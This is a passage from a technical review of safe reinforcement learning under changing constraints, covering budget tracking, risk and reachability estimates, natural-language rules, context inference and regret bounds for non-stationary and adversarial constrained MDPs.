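where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and μ is the smallest probability of any transition that can occur. With 100 states, 4 actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,430 samples per pair, or 570,000 in total. If the rarest transition had a probability of one in 10,000, the method would need 100 times as many. The calculation also assumes a simulator that can start from any state, which is rarely possible with physical equipment.

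*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) connects these results to the stricter requirement of no damage at all. If we record a failure only when the remaining budget falls below zero, staying within a budget of M units is the same as never failing. Any method that learns to avoid damage entirely can therefore also handle a positive budget. The paper proves that, for a finite problem, its method identifies all unsafe actions after a finite expected number of samples. Applying the method directly requires a separate safe-or-unsafe label for each possible remaining budget. An action that is safe with some budget is also safe with a larger one, so the minimal budget replaces those labels with a single number.

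In a test of the zero-damage version, a simulated robot had to reach a goal by moving around an obstacle. An agent that had already learned which actions were unsafe reached the goal in all 100 test runs at each stage of training. A standard agent reached it in 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 training episodes, and again in 49 of 100 after 50,000. The comparison leaves out the two million episodes used to learn which actions were unsafe, so it doesn't show that the method reduces total training. It could still do so if the same robot later had to learn many tasks in the same room.

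### Budgets for tasks that never end

A fixed total budget does not suit a task without episodes, because any policy with a positive average cost eventually uses it up. Yu and colleagues instead give the policy the amount by which its total cost so far exceeds the total allowed so far. If the limit is 0.1 per step, a step with no cost reduces this excess by 0.1, so the agent can make up for earlier violations.

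Sauté's penalty would be a poor fit here because it treats every violation as final. Yu and colleagues instead use a reward that depends on how the excess changes, where z now stands for the excess and z′ for its value after the step:

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

The function Φ is zero when there is no excess, grows with the square of the excess up to a value W, and grows linearly after that. Over a run that starts with no excess, the rewards add up to the total ordinary reward minus Φ of the final excess, because the intermediate Φ terms cancel. The agent is therefore penalized only for excess that remains at the end.

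The slope of Φ acts like a multiplier. It is Λz/W when the excess z is between 0 and W, and Λ beyond that. Yu and colleagues set W to the square root of the number of steps and Λ to 2 divided by the margin by which some policy can meet the constraint. For a run of 10,000 steps and a margin of 0.5, W is 100 and Λ is 4. At an excess of 25, the penalty for each further unit is 1, and it rises to its maximum of 4 at an excess of 100. Capping the slope keeps the reward at each step bounded, which the proof of their √T guarantee requires.

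Besides a finite problem, the guarantee makes the demanding assumption that the learner knows in advance the reward and cost functions, the margin, bounds on how much long-run value varies between states, and the length of the run. In a small simulated problem with 32,000 steps and ten runs, the average violation and the average loss of reward both shrank over time. Two of the earlier algorithms in the comparison had total violations that kept growing in proportion to time, and one of them earned more than the best compliant policy only because of these violations.

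The proof covers a fixed limit. If the limit changed, the operator would again have to decide whether the new one counts earlier cost, and in a long run the difference is large. Suppose the limit falls from 0.1 to 0.05 after 10,000 steps. Applying the new limit only from then on leaves the excess unchanged, but applying it to the whole run raises the excess by 500 units. Even if the agent incurred no further cost, it would need another 10,000 steps to remove that increase.

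## Giving the policy risk estimates or written rules

The limit, the multiplier and the remaining budget all concern how much cost the agent may incur. A vehicle with 8 units of budget left still has to learn which places and manoeuvres incur cost, and what it has learned may be wrong once the operator changes what counts as a cost. To address this, researchers have also tried giving the policy an estimate of how close the agent is to danger or a written description of what it must avoid.

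### Predicting the number of steps until a cost

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, a separate network predicts from the current state how many steps remain before the agent incurs a cost. After each episode, the training program labels every state with the number of actions the agent took between that state and the cost, and the network learns to predict these labels. If a robot enters a hazard at step 50, for example, the state at step 47 gets the label 3. If an episode has no cost, all its states get the largest label, which is 80 steps in the navigation tasks and 40 in the others.

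It outputs a probability for each interval of four steps, or 20 probabilities for a horizon of 80 steps, and the policy receives these together with the state. The average number of steps until a cost would be less informative. Suppose one agent is certain to incur a cost in 20 steps, and another will incur one after either 2 or 38 steps with equal probability. The average is 20 for both, but the second agent may have to react immediately.

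The training data come from many versions of the policy. The fixed-size buffer that stores the episodes discards the oldest ones, because the researchers found that data from very different policies eventually become irrelevant to the current one.

A small grid world shows why the extra input might help. An agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water. Early failures led a standard algorithm to assign low values to every cell, and it ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start. When its input also included the true distance to the nearest water, it assigned low values only near the water and learned to reach the goal.

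The main experiments use learned predictions instead of true distances. A simulated hand with 24 joints turns a pen without dropping it, a car drives through traffic with a limit of one on its collision cost, and a point robot travels to goals or presses buttons among hazards with a limit of 10. The researchers trained four algorithms with and without the predictions, five times each. CRPO, the only one of the four not yet introduced, alternates between raising reward and reducing cost. Each cell gives the result without the predictions, then with them:

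| Algorithm | Pen: failures in training | Driving: success rate | Driving: total cost in training | Goals: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimization | 6,667 → 4,797 | 9% → 47% | 2,715 → 1,997 | 6.3 → 11.6 |
| PID Lagrangian | 6,629 → 5,311 | 8% → 12% | 2,471 → 2,001 | 3.0 → 7.3 |
| Sauté | 9,100 → 6,316 | 8% → 15% | 10,170 → 8,682 | 3.6 → 4.5 |
| CRPO | 5,752 → 4,626 | 22% → 53% | 2,966 → 2,889 | 7.5 → 10.5 |

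Every average improved, but some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The 47% success rate, for example, has a reported spread of ±34 percentage points.

Sauté had poor results on the pen and driving tasks, much worse than on the navigation tasks, where it kept cost lowest. The remaining budget doesn't change until the first failure, so it gives the policy no warning before then. The researchers hypothesize that this explains the difference.

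On the navigation tasks, the predictions improved reward more than safety. With constrained policy optimization, the average cost on the goal task fell only from 1.61 to 1.49 per 100 steps, still above the limit of 1. The paper reports reductions of 20%, 27% and 30% for robots that use laser range readings, depth images and colour images, respectively, but these percentages match the reduction in cost above the limit. Total cost fell by about 7%, 13% and 15%.

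The researchers also tried other risk estimates with constrained policy optimization. The current policy's expected likelihood of reaching an unsafe state did not help, probably because the algorithm's cost critic already captures it. A distribution over steps trained only on the current policy's episodes helped, but less than one trained on episodes from a mixture of recent policies.

The network estimates risk only over a short horizon, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. A vehicle that enters a long single-track road with a cliff at the end may already be in serious danger, but the cliff is too many steps away to affect the estimate. The network also ignores how large each cost is.

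### When the definition of cost changes

The steps-to-cost estimate remains valid under a new limit, but a new cost function makes it wrong. If roadworks close a lane that was open during training, the policy still receives the network's prediction that driving there is safe.

The estimate may be fairly easy to repair. If the stored episodes contain enough information to recalculate the cost, a program can relabel them under the new definition and retrain the network, which usually has just two hidden layers of 64 units. The policy might even adapt without retraining, since "four steps from a cost" means the same thing under the new definition. But the policy also receives the ordinary observation, and may have learned directly from it that the lane is safe. The researchers did not test this kind of change on a finished policy.

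Their closest experiment is the transfer, described earlier, from the button task to the goal task, where the costs come from a different mix of hazards. A new policy with the frozen network learned faster at first but ended up worse than one whose network had trained on the goal task from scratch. Continuing to train the transferred network removed that disadvantage and brought cost within the limit sooner.

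The labels also depend on how the agent behaved. Suppose a cautious driver always brakes 30 metres before an obstacle. The recorded episodes contain no collisions, so the states just before braking look safe, although a driver who braked much later would crash. The estimate measures how soon earlier policies incurred a cost, not whether the agent could still avoid one.

### Reachability values from current observations

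A reachability value answers that second question directly. For a state s, it is

V(s) = max over possible manoeuvres of ( min over future times of the distance to the nearest obstacle )

V is the smallest distance the robot will have from an obstacle if it takes the best evasive action from now on. Distance counts as negative inside an obstacle, so the robot can avoid a collision if V is positive but not if it is negative.

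The car in the earlier braking example needs 20 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so V is 5 if an obstacle is 25 metres ahead and −5 if it is 15 metres ahead. V measures the safety margin, and its gradient gives the change of state that would increase that margin fastest.

Calculating V exactly takes seconds to minutes even for a robot with only a few state variables, and standard grid-based methods become impractical beyond about five or six variables. A robot that discovers obstacles as it moves can't repeat this calculation for every new observation. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, therefore trains neural networks in advance on solutions for many example environments. During operation, the network approximates V from the robot's current view of its surroundings, so when a new obstacle appears in the sensor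 data, the approximation changes with the next update.

In three of the five methods, a large network processes the observation and generates the weights of a much smaller network. The controller can then query the small network hundreds of times per second, while the large one runs only when the observation changes. Another method handles moving obstacles by learning a value for one robot and one obstacle in relative coordinates, then combining the values for however many obstacles are nearby.

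Most of these networks learn only the difference between the current distance and V, which in the braking example is the stopping distance. This difference can't be negative, because the smallest future gap can't exceed the present one. Derajić builds this constraint into the network, so the predicted value inside a detected obstacle is never positive, however inaccurate the network is. Just outside the obstacle, however, the network can still underestimate the stopping distance, so a state from which the car can't avoid crashing may look safe.

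In simulations and in tests with ground and flying robots, the learned values helped robots avoid collisions better than distance-based and hand-designed alternatives did. The benefit was greatest with moving obstacles and with planners that planned only a short way ahead. These planners and safety filters use the value as a constraint on the robot's motion. A reinforcement learning policy could take the value as an input, as with the steps-to-cost estimate, but the experiments do not test how well a policy would learn to use it.

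The method can respond to a new obstacle without retraining, provided that the sensors detect it and the scene resembles the training examples. If a lane is closed but nothing on the road marks the closure, someone has to add it to the map first. Changed dynamics are a bigger problem because the network learned stopping distances for a particular braking power. In the earlier example where rain halves the braking power, the car 30 metres from an obstacle has a true value of −10, but a network trained for dry roads would still predict about 10.

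### Turning a written rule into a map

Some requirements are easier to write down than to measure with sensors. Yang, Hu and colleagues built a benchmark for them, HazardWorld, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2021). In its grid version, an agent collects a ball, a box and a key on a map with lava, water and grass. It sees the 7 × 7 cells around it and receives one written rule per episode. The rules come in three types:

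- A budgetary rule limits how often the agent may enter a type of cell, such as lava at most five times.
- A relational rule sets a minimum distance, such as staying more than two steps away from water.
- A sequential rule applies only after some event, such as a ban on water once the agent has walked on grass.

Crowd workers wrote 984 rules for the grid and 2,381 for a second version with a simulated robot.

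Yang and colleagues train a constraint interpreter to translate each rule into a form the policy can use. One part uses the rule and the observation to mark which visible cells are forbidden. For sequential rules, it also keeps a memory of where the agent has been. Another part predicts the numerical limit from the rule.

The system then builds a second map to track the budget. Every cell that would incur a cost gets the cost so far minus the limit, and every other cell gets zero. If the rule allows five steps on lava and the agent has taken three, each lava cell contains −2, which is the remaining budget with its sign reversed. When the budget is exactly used up, the second map is zero everywhere, so the policy needs the first map to tell lava from safe ground. The system stacks both maps on the observation and gives the policy the predicted limit.

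Training has two stages. First, a randomly moving agent collects data, and the interpreter learns from the true forbidden cells and limits. Then the policy learns with the interpreter's predictions as its costs. The algorithm updates the policy to improve reward, then moves it back towards satisfying the constraint. Training both at once worked less well because the policy adapted to the interpreter's early mistakes.

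### Tests on new wordings and combined rules

The researchers withheld 20% of the texts for testing, but those texts described the same constraints used in training. The tests therefore measure whether the agent can follow a familiar rule in new wording, not how it would handle a rule about a fourth type of terrain.

In one test, the key was worth −3 instead of 3, so the agent had to learn to avoid it. The interpreter stayed frozen, and the policy continued training on the new reward without any true costs. The comparison method fed the text and the observation directly into one network. Across the benchmark, the system with the interpreter earned up to 11 times as much reward and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8. The reward ratio is high partly because the comparison method learned so little in most of these tests.

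With the original reward and new wordings, the interpreter-based agent again had the fewest violations. It also did better than the alternatives when it had to follow several rules at once, although it had trained on one rule at a time and received no further training. To combine the rules, the researchers added the maps together. This is an advantage over methods that need a new policy for each combination of constraints.

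During testing, the system counts costs from the map the interpreter predicts. If the interpreter misses a lava cell, the policy gets no warning before entering it, and the budget doesn't fall afterwards. Yang and colleagues limit only the expected number of violations, and they describe the benchmark as far from solved.

### Judging violations with pretrained language models

HazardWorld's interpreter needs the true forbidden cells during training, so someone still has to turn each rule into a cost function. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, remove that requirement by comparing the rule with a description of what the agent is doing:

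1. GPT-3.5 rewrites the rule in a shorter and less ambiguous form.
2. A smaller language model converts the rewritten rule into a vector, which the policy also receives as an input.
3. A program describes the current observation and action in words, using fixed templates, and the smaller model converts this description into a second vector.
4. If the two vectors are similar enough, the system records a cost of 1, and otherwise 0.

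PPO-Lagrangian then trains the policy on these predicted costs. On a grid with randomly placed terrain, the predictions caught 98% of violations, and about 90% of the violations they flagged were real. Before the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model, it caught only 87%. The fine-tuning uses pairs of rules labeled by whether they forbid the same thing, so people still supply some knowledge of what the rules mean, as well as the description templates.

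Rewriting the rules also helped. On a map filled with lava except for one winding path, the agent broke its rule 3.2 times per episode with rewritten rules and 6.8 times with the originals. Asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 directly whether the agent had broken the rule gave worse results, though both models are now several generations old.

When a small recurrent network replaced the pretrained encoder, cost prediction failed and the policy's training collapsed. When the same network only encoded the rule for the policy, and the true costs were available, the policy performed very well. With these rules, the pretraining therefore helped with judging violations, which was the hard part.

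In some tasks, the agent trained on predicted costs violated its rules less often than agents trained on true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that the predictor misclassifies some risky but permitted actions as violations, which makes the policy more cautious. If so, the low violation counts are partly due to prediction errors.

The method also lacks some abilities of HazardWorld's interpreter. The designer sets the limit as a training parameter, so the system doesn't read "at most five times" from the rule. It judges each step from that step's description alone, so a sequential rule would work only if the description included the relevant history. The main experiments use 20 rules per task and include no separate test on withheld rules. They show that an agent can learn from free-form text without true costs, but they give less evidence about how agents handle new rules than the HazardWorld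 tests do.

### Language models that receive safety rules at run time

A similar idea applies to chatbots. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) train a language model to follow safety rules in its system prompt, the text that an operator places before a conversation. For example, a game studio might allow descriptions of fights but not of severed limbs. The researchers define eight categories of risk and generate rules for all 256 subsets that could be allowed, using ten templates to produce 2,560 different texts. They pair each training question with several rules and score candidate answers, with a large penalty for disallowed content, a medium one for not addressing the question, and a small one for risky content that the rule allows. The model first learns to imitate good answers and then to prefer them to worse ones.

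The researchers withheld three risk categories from training to test new rules. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with the same model after this training. Both had the rules in their prompts:

| Answers | Original, familiar rules | Trained, familiar rules | Original, new rules | Trained, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and within the rules | 23.7% | 52.0% | 14.7% | 42.8% |
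| Helpful but against the rules | 2.0% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 8.0% |

The trained model made much better use of what the rules allowed, but it also broke them more than twice as often. In a separate test with human judges and five realistic sets of rules, 8% of its answers were helpful but against the rules. Errors were most common when the rules allowed only part of a request.

As in the methods for robots, one set of weights learns from many sampled rules and receives the current rule as an input. The penalties act as multipliers, but they stay fixed instead of being adjusted to keep violations below a limit. Unlike a robot's policy, the model learns from prepared pairs of answers, not by acting in an environment and accumulating cost. Anyone who can edit the rules can also loosen them, so Zhang and colleagues recommend that the provider review each set of rules and that end users have no access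 to them.

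## Detecting and predicting changes that nobody announces

An operator can enter a new limit or rule, but the agent has to infer other changes from what it observes, such as wear in a vehicle's brakes or more aggressive driving by others. Some methods infer the current conditions and adapt the policy or the constraint to them, and others also forecast future conditions. Theorists have studied how much reward and safety an agent loses while it adapts.

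### Inferring the context from recent transitions

A context encoder is a neural network that compresses recent experience into a short vector. The policy or the constraint receives this vector as an extra input, much as it would receive a limit. In Tomashevskiy's driving system, the encoder reads the first transitions (state, action and next state) of each episode and typically outputs 8 to 32 numbers.

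The encoder trains together with a second network that predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the vector. On a wet road the same braking slows the car less, so the predictions improve if the vector contains information about the road surface. A second training term keeps vectors from different parts of an episode similar, which encourages the encoder to describe the conditions of the whole episode instead of the vehicle's current position.

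This encoder doesn't receive the cost as an input. It can detect rain or denser traffic, but if only a safety rule changes, the transitions stay the same and so does the vector. To detect a changed cost function, the encoder needs costs among its inputs.

### Why evidence about safety is scarce

Suppose the vehicle receives a cost of 1 whenever it is less than 10 metres from the car ahead, and the required distance then rises to 15 metres without notice. A vehicle that keeps 20 metres away receives a cost of 0 both before and after the change. One that follows at 12 metres detects the change at once, but only by violating the new rule. If the required distance later returns to 10 metres, a vehicle that now keeps 15 metres away can discover this only by following more closely, without knowing whether that is allowed.

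Detection is even slower when costs are rare. If the collision rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 1,000 trips, it takes about 7,700 trips on average, with about 15 collisions, before the evidence favours the higher rate by 20 to 1. A signal that varies at every step is more useful. Tomashevskiy's system predicts clearance, which is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed. Shrinking clearance can reveal rising danger before a crash. This works only for hazards that give a measurable warning, so it can't help with a rule that can be observed only through the cost.

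### Recognising a task from trial episodes

*Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) does include the cost. Its method, COSTA, uses meta-learning, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. COSTA learns offline from recordings of several tasks that share dynamics and rewards but have different cost functions. In one example, a four-legged robot walks in the same direction in every task, but the safe route differs.

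In each recording, the robot mostly stayed on the safe route for that task, so an encoder can learn to tell the tasks apart by the robot's route and ignore the costs. This fails after deployment, because the robot's route then depends on which task the encoder has inferred.

COSTA trains a classifier for each task to predict which transitions incur a cost, then uses the classifiers to relabel the recordings so that the encoder can't identify a task from movement alone. The encoder must give nearby vectors to recordings labeled with the same task's costs, even if they come from different tasks, and distant vectors to recordings that have the same movements but different tasks' costs.

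During deployment, the agent tries up to ten stored vectors from each training task and ends a trial once its cost exceeds the limit by a set margin. It ranks highest the trials that earned high reward at acceptable cost, and computes its final vector from the best ones. The cut-off limits the violation in each trial but doesn't prevent it. With three tasks and ten vectors per task, trying every vector once takes 30 episodes, and in 20 of them the agent uses a vector from the wrong task.

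Guan and colleagues compared COSTA with three other context-encoder methods, FOCAL, CORRO and PEARL, all rebuilt on the same safe offline algorithm. The table gives the average reward over six simulated robot environments, with the cost in brackets, scaled so that the limit is 1:

| Method | After offline training | After adapting through trials |
|---|---|---|
| COSTA | 697 (0.43) | 689 (0.45) |
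| FOCAL | 656 (0.65) | 593 (3.86) |
| CORRO | 701 (1.80) | 599 (5.42) |
| PEARL | 626 (1.85) | 611 (4.66) |

FOCAL's average cost was within the limit after offline training but almost four times the limit when the agent had to identify the task itself. When the researchers told it which task it faced, the cost was 0.53. Its policy could therefore comply, but the agent failed to identify the task correctly.

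The choice of trials seems to matter at least as much as the relabelling. Replacing COSTA's trials with Thompson sampling, a standard method that acts on randomly drawn guesses about the task, raised the cost to 1.43 in one environment and 5.60 in another. Without the relabelling step, the cost stayed at 0.38 in the first environment and rose to 5.21 in the second.

The published costs are averages over evaluation episodes, so they apparently exclude violations that occur during the trials. Because every stored vector comes from a training task, the method is better suited to recognising a constraint from training than to handling a new one.

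Tomashevskiy traces the longer line of work that COSTA belongs to. In 2021, Chen and colleagues inferred hidden context and used it to check plans against constraints known in advance. Wen and colleagues made the starting policy safer for an agent that has seen nothing of its new task. Khattar and colleagues proved guarantees on reward and constraint violation across related CMDPs, and in 2025 Yuan and colleagues aimed for safety at all times when each task depends on the one before. According to Tomashevskiy, these methods adapt to the current or newly encountered task, but none predicts future constraints from a forecast of the context.

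### Setting constraints from a forecast

LILAC+, the method in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, adjusts constraints to both the current and the predicted context. In its driving experiments, a vehicle merges onto a motorway, and the context consists of traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the level of sensor noise. A simple forecaster predicts the next context from how often one context has followed another, with a bias towards no change.

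If the forecast is for dense traffic, LILAC+ requires larger gaps and more time before a possible collision. It also compares how fast the agent needs to adapt with how fast it can:

ρ = (predicted change in context / steps until the change) / available adaptation speed

If the context will shift by 6 units over 10 steps and the agent can safely handle 0.4 units per step, ρ is 1.5. Whenever ρ is above 1, LILAC+ tightens the safety thresholds, because the context may change faster than the agent can safely handle. The speed the agent can handle is hard to measure. The implementation uses the largest recent shift that the agent handled without resorting to a fallback action. This gives the size of a change rather than its speed, and the paper doesn't state how many steps the recovery may take, so it is unclear whether 1 is the right cutoff for ρ.

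The last component converts the remaining budget B into a maximum cost for the next step:

τ = (B / N) × 1 / (1 + αR + β max(0, ρ − 1))

N is the number of steps left, R is the predicted risk, and α and β are weights. With 8 units left for 40 steps, the basic allowance is 0.2 per step. If αR = 1, β = 2 and ρ = 1.5, the allowance falls to about 0.07. If the agent never exceeds its allowance, the total stays within the limit, because each step uses at most 1/N of what is left. Unused allowance carries over to later steps.

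This conversion suits costs that come in small amounts. If each unsafe step costs 1, an allowance of 0.2 forbids every unsafe step, and the agent can't use the 8 units in its budget until only eight steps remain.

An action has to pass all these checks, and otherwise the system replaces it, as a shield does. Under strong changes in context, averaged over 30 runs, the results were:

| Method | Steps in violation | Reward |
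|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.8 | 119.5 |
| LILAC+ | 1.6 | 109.7 |

Most of the improvement came from having constraints at all. Compared with fixed constraints, LILAC+ cut violations by two thirds but earned 8% less reward. Stricter fixed constraints might also have reduced both violations and reward, but the comparison doesn't include them. LILAC+ kept slightly less clearance than the agent with fixed constraints, so it wasn't just keeping a greater distance everywhere.

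The paper also reports fewer violations in stationary conditions, under changes similar to those in training, and under changes left out of training, but it gives exact figures only for the strong changes. In all the tests, the detector read the context directly from the simulator. The experiments therefore show what adaptive constraints can do when the context is known, but don't test whether the agent could have detected a hidden change.

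### Leaving room for forecasting errors

Tomashevskiy's later system uses the encoder's vectors instead. A second network takes the vectors of past episodes and forecasts those of at least the next ten, with an estimate of the uncertainty. The system adjusts this estimate using a method called conformal calibration. It measures how far earlier forecasts were from the true vectors, then draws a region around each new forecast, large enough to have contained the true vector in a chosen share of past cases, such as 95%.

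A third network predicts a pessimistic value for future clearance. The real clearance should fall below this value only with a small probability q. The system generates candidate sequences of steering, throttle and braking, and simulates each one. It accepts a sequence only if the predicted clearance is large enough at every step for the contexts it samples from the region. If no sequence passes, the vehicle uses its fallback action, such as braking in its lane.

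Tomashevskiy proves that an accepted plan keeps the required clearance for the next n steps with probability at least 1 − α − nq, where α is the chance that the true context lies outside the region. With α = 0.05, q = 0.01 and n = 10, the probability is at least 85%. For longer drives, Tomashevskiy adds up the failure probabilities of successive ten-step blocks. Over 100 steps the total is 1.5, which exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

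A 1% bound over 100 steps would require α + nq to be at most 0.001. If half of that were allotted to α, the miss rate, checking that it is 0.0005 would take about 2,000 past episodes, and conditions may well change while they are collected.

The theorem also doesn't quite match the procedure. The context stays constant within an episode, and the proof uses the region for that episode, but the procedure checks step k of a plan against the region forecast for k episodes later.

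### Driving results as changes become more frequent

Tomashevskiy tested the system on the same merging task with two learning algorithms, PPO and deep Q-networks (DQN), three times each. He varied the probability that the context would stay the same from one episode to the next. The table gives collision rates in per cent, without and then with the safety system:

| Chance that the context stays the same | DQN | PPO |
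|---|---|---|
| 100% (stationary) | 5.55 → 0.21 | 5.44 → 0.21 |
| 95% (seen) | 9.34 → 0.12 | 5.72 → 0.28 |
| 85% (seen) | 9.90 → 0.74 | 10.95 → 0.31 |
| 70% (unseen) | 18.83 → 0.20 | 16.21 → 0.21 |
| 50% (unseen) | 19.12 → 0.95 | 16.56 → 0.20 |

"Unseen" here means that the context switched more often than it did while Tomashevskiy was tuning the system, not that the traffic was of a new kind. Reward rose slightly in most settings but fell slightly for DQN at 95% and 50%.

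The study also tested partial versions of the method at the 70% setting. The collision rate was 6.72% with fixed constraints and 2.74% with constraints that used only the current context. Adding uncalibrated forecasts lowered the rate only slightly, to 2.03%, but calibrating them to allow for forecast errors lowered it to 0.21%.

The system also reduced collisions on the highway, intersection and racetrack layouts. The collision rate fell from 6.18% to 0.49% on the intersection and from 7.94% to 0.35% on the racetrack. The summary lists 11.76% and 0.34% for the highway, but those are exactly the averages of the merging results in the table above. The summary's merging row has different numbers, so the highway and merging labels may have been switched.

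### When the forecast is wrong

If a forecast predicts danger that doesn't come, the vehicle is needlessly slow, and if it misses a change, the vehicle keeps using constraints meant for the old conditions. Both papers acknowledge that their safety properties fail when the context estimate is poor, but neither measures the damage by testing the system with wrong forecasts. The closest evidence is that collisions rose roughly tenfold when Tomashevskiy removed the calibration.

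The forecaster in LILAC+ outputs only the most likely sequence of contexts. If the current context usually persists, the forecaster predicts no change, however dangerous a change would be. The required adaptation speed is then zero, so ρ is zero and adds no caution before a rare change. A region of plausible contexts can include such a change if something similar happened in the calibration period. Neither approach helps much with a kind of change that has not happened before.

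### Bounds for a problem that drifts

Other theoretical work studies how well an agent can do without identifying the context, if it simply keeps learning while the rewards, costs and dynamics change between episodes.

The usual measure is dynamic regret, which is the reward of the best policy that satisfies an episode's constraint minus the reward of the policy the agent used, summed over K episodes. The best policy changes with the conditions, so an agent can't score well by using one compromise policy in every episode.

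Past data are useless if everything can change completely in every episode. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) notes that worst-case bounds on dynamic regret are impossible without further assumptions. The usual assumption is a variation budget B, which caps the total change over the run. The change between two episodes is the sum, over all time steps, of the largest changes in reward, cost and transition probabilities. If episodes have 100 steps and the cost function jumps by 0.5 at every step from one episode to the next, that jump uses 50 units of B. A steady drift that adds up to the same change over 1,000 episodes also uses 50 units.

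*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2022) and *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) both prove bounds of this kind. Their algorithms weigh reward against the constraint with a multiplier-like variable and periodically restart, discarding what they have learned. Too many restarts waste good data, but with too few the agent relies on outdated data. For 100,000 episodes and B = 8, Wei and colleagues' formula gives a restart every 250 episodes.

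The table shows how the bounds grow with K and B, leaving out logarithms and the size of the problem:

| Result | Dynamic regret | Total violation | Must B be known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, finite states, known safety margin | K^(2/3) B^(1/3) | K^(2/3) B^(1/3) | Yes |
| Ding and Lavaei, linear model | K^(3/4) B^(1/3) | K^(3/4) B^(1/3) | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, finite states | K^(4/5) B^(1/3) | 0 for large K | Yes |
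| Wei and colleagues, finite states | K^(8/9) B^(1/3) | 0 for large K | No |

In Ding and Lavaei's bounds, B also includes how much the best policy changes. When B is unknown, Wei and colleagues add a second learning algorithm that chooses how often to restart, and the bound becomes weaker.

With B fixed, running ten times as many episodes lowers the bound on average regret by 54% in the table's first row and by 23% in its last. But if conditions keep changing at a constant rate, B grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. Even the strongest regret bound in the table then grows as fast as K, so it no longer implies that average regret shrinks. The guarantees are informative only if changes become rarer or smaller over time.

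The zero-violation guarantee also requires a very large number of episodes, K. For a tiny problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a safety margin of 1, K must exceed 10⁵⁰. The algorithm may do well much earlier, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Why a small total violation still allows failures

The violation in these bounds is a sum over episodes, so safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. If the limit is 10 and the policy's expected cost is 20 in 500 episodes and 0 in another 500, the total violation is zero even though 500 episodes broke the limit. Wei and colleagues reach zero total violation in a similar way, by aiming for a slightly stricter constraint so that later slack makes up for earlier violations.

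Ding and Lavaei justify using the sum by pointing to energy systems, where supply and demand only have to balance in the long run. Like other long-run measures, the sum works better for limiting energy use than for preventing collisions.

*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) counts only the episodes above the limit, which makes the total violation in the example 5,000. This is a much better measure, but a bound on it still permits failures. If the bound grows like the square root of the number of episodes, it allows a total violation on the order of 100 units over 10,000 episodes. That could be 100 episodes that each exceed the limit by 1, or a single episode that exceeds it by 100. Each term is also an expected cost, which can be within the limit even when some individual trips are dangerous.

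### When an adversary chooses the costs

Some theory drops the variation budget, which rules out continual large changes, and lets an adversary choose what happens in each episode. In much of this work, the adversary controls only the rewards, while costs come from a fixed distribution. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses this setting. So does *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026), which proves K^(3/4) bounds on regret and violation. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) claims an algorithm with the best possible growth in K that still runs efficiently when there are many states.

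If the adversary also controls the costs, a result by Mannor and colleagues from 2009 limits what any algorithm can achieve. Suppose that going fast earns 1 per episode, while going slow earns nothing and exactly meets the limit. In the first half of the run, each fast episode exceeds the limit by 1. What happens in the second half is up to the adversary:

- If fast episodes now come in 1 below the limit, always going fast meets the limit on average and earns K. An agent that went slow in the first half can earn at most K/2.
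- If fast episodes still exceed the limit by 1, an agent that went fast in the first half has a total violation of K/2 and no way to make up for it.

During the first half, the agent can't know which will happen, so it risks either regret or constraint violation that grows in proportion to K.

*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) points out that the argument depends on comparing the agent with a policy that is safe only on average. Zhu and colleagues instead compare the agent with the best fixed policy that is safe in every episode. In the example, only going slow qualifies, so a cautious agent has no regret. They prove that both regret and violation grow like √K, even though safe episodes do not cancel unsafe ones when violation is counted.

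Their result depends on two demanding conditions. First, the agent must learn the full cost function after each episode, including what the actions it didn't take would have cost. Safety evidence is then no longer scarce, but few real vehicles would get such information. Second, some policy must be safe in every episode. If roadworks alternate daily between two routes, and the policy has no information about which is closed, neither route meets this condition.

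Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, let the agent observe only the costs of its own actions. In return, they compare the agent's reward with only a fraction of the best reward possible without constraints. The fraction is ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is now the margin by which some policy satisfies the constraint at every step of every episode. Costs range from −1 to 1, so ρ is at most 1. A margin of 0.25 gives a fraction of 20%, and the largest margin gives only half. When an adversary chooses the costs, their violation bound also allows episodes that satisfy the constraint with room to spare to cancel out violations in others.

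The algorithm detects changes in costs through the agent's own constraint violations. While the total violation observed is small enough to be due to chance, the algorithm estimates each cost by averaging all past observations. Once the total exceeds an allowance that grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, it gives recent observations more weight. A long safe period delays this response, because earlier slack offsets the new violations in the total.

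## Shields that adapt when the safety requirement changes

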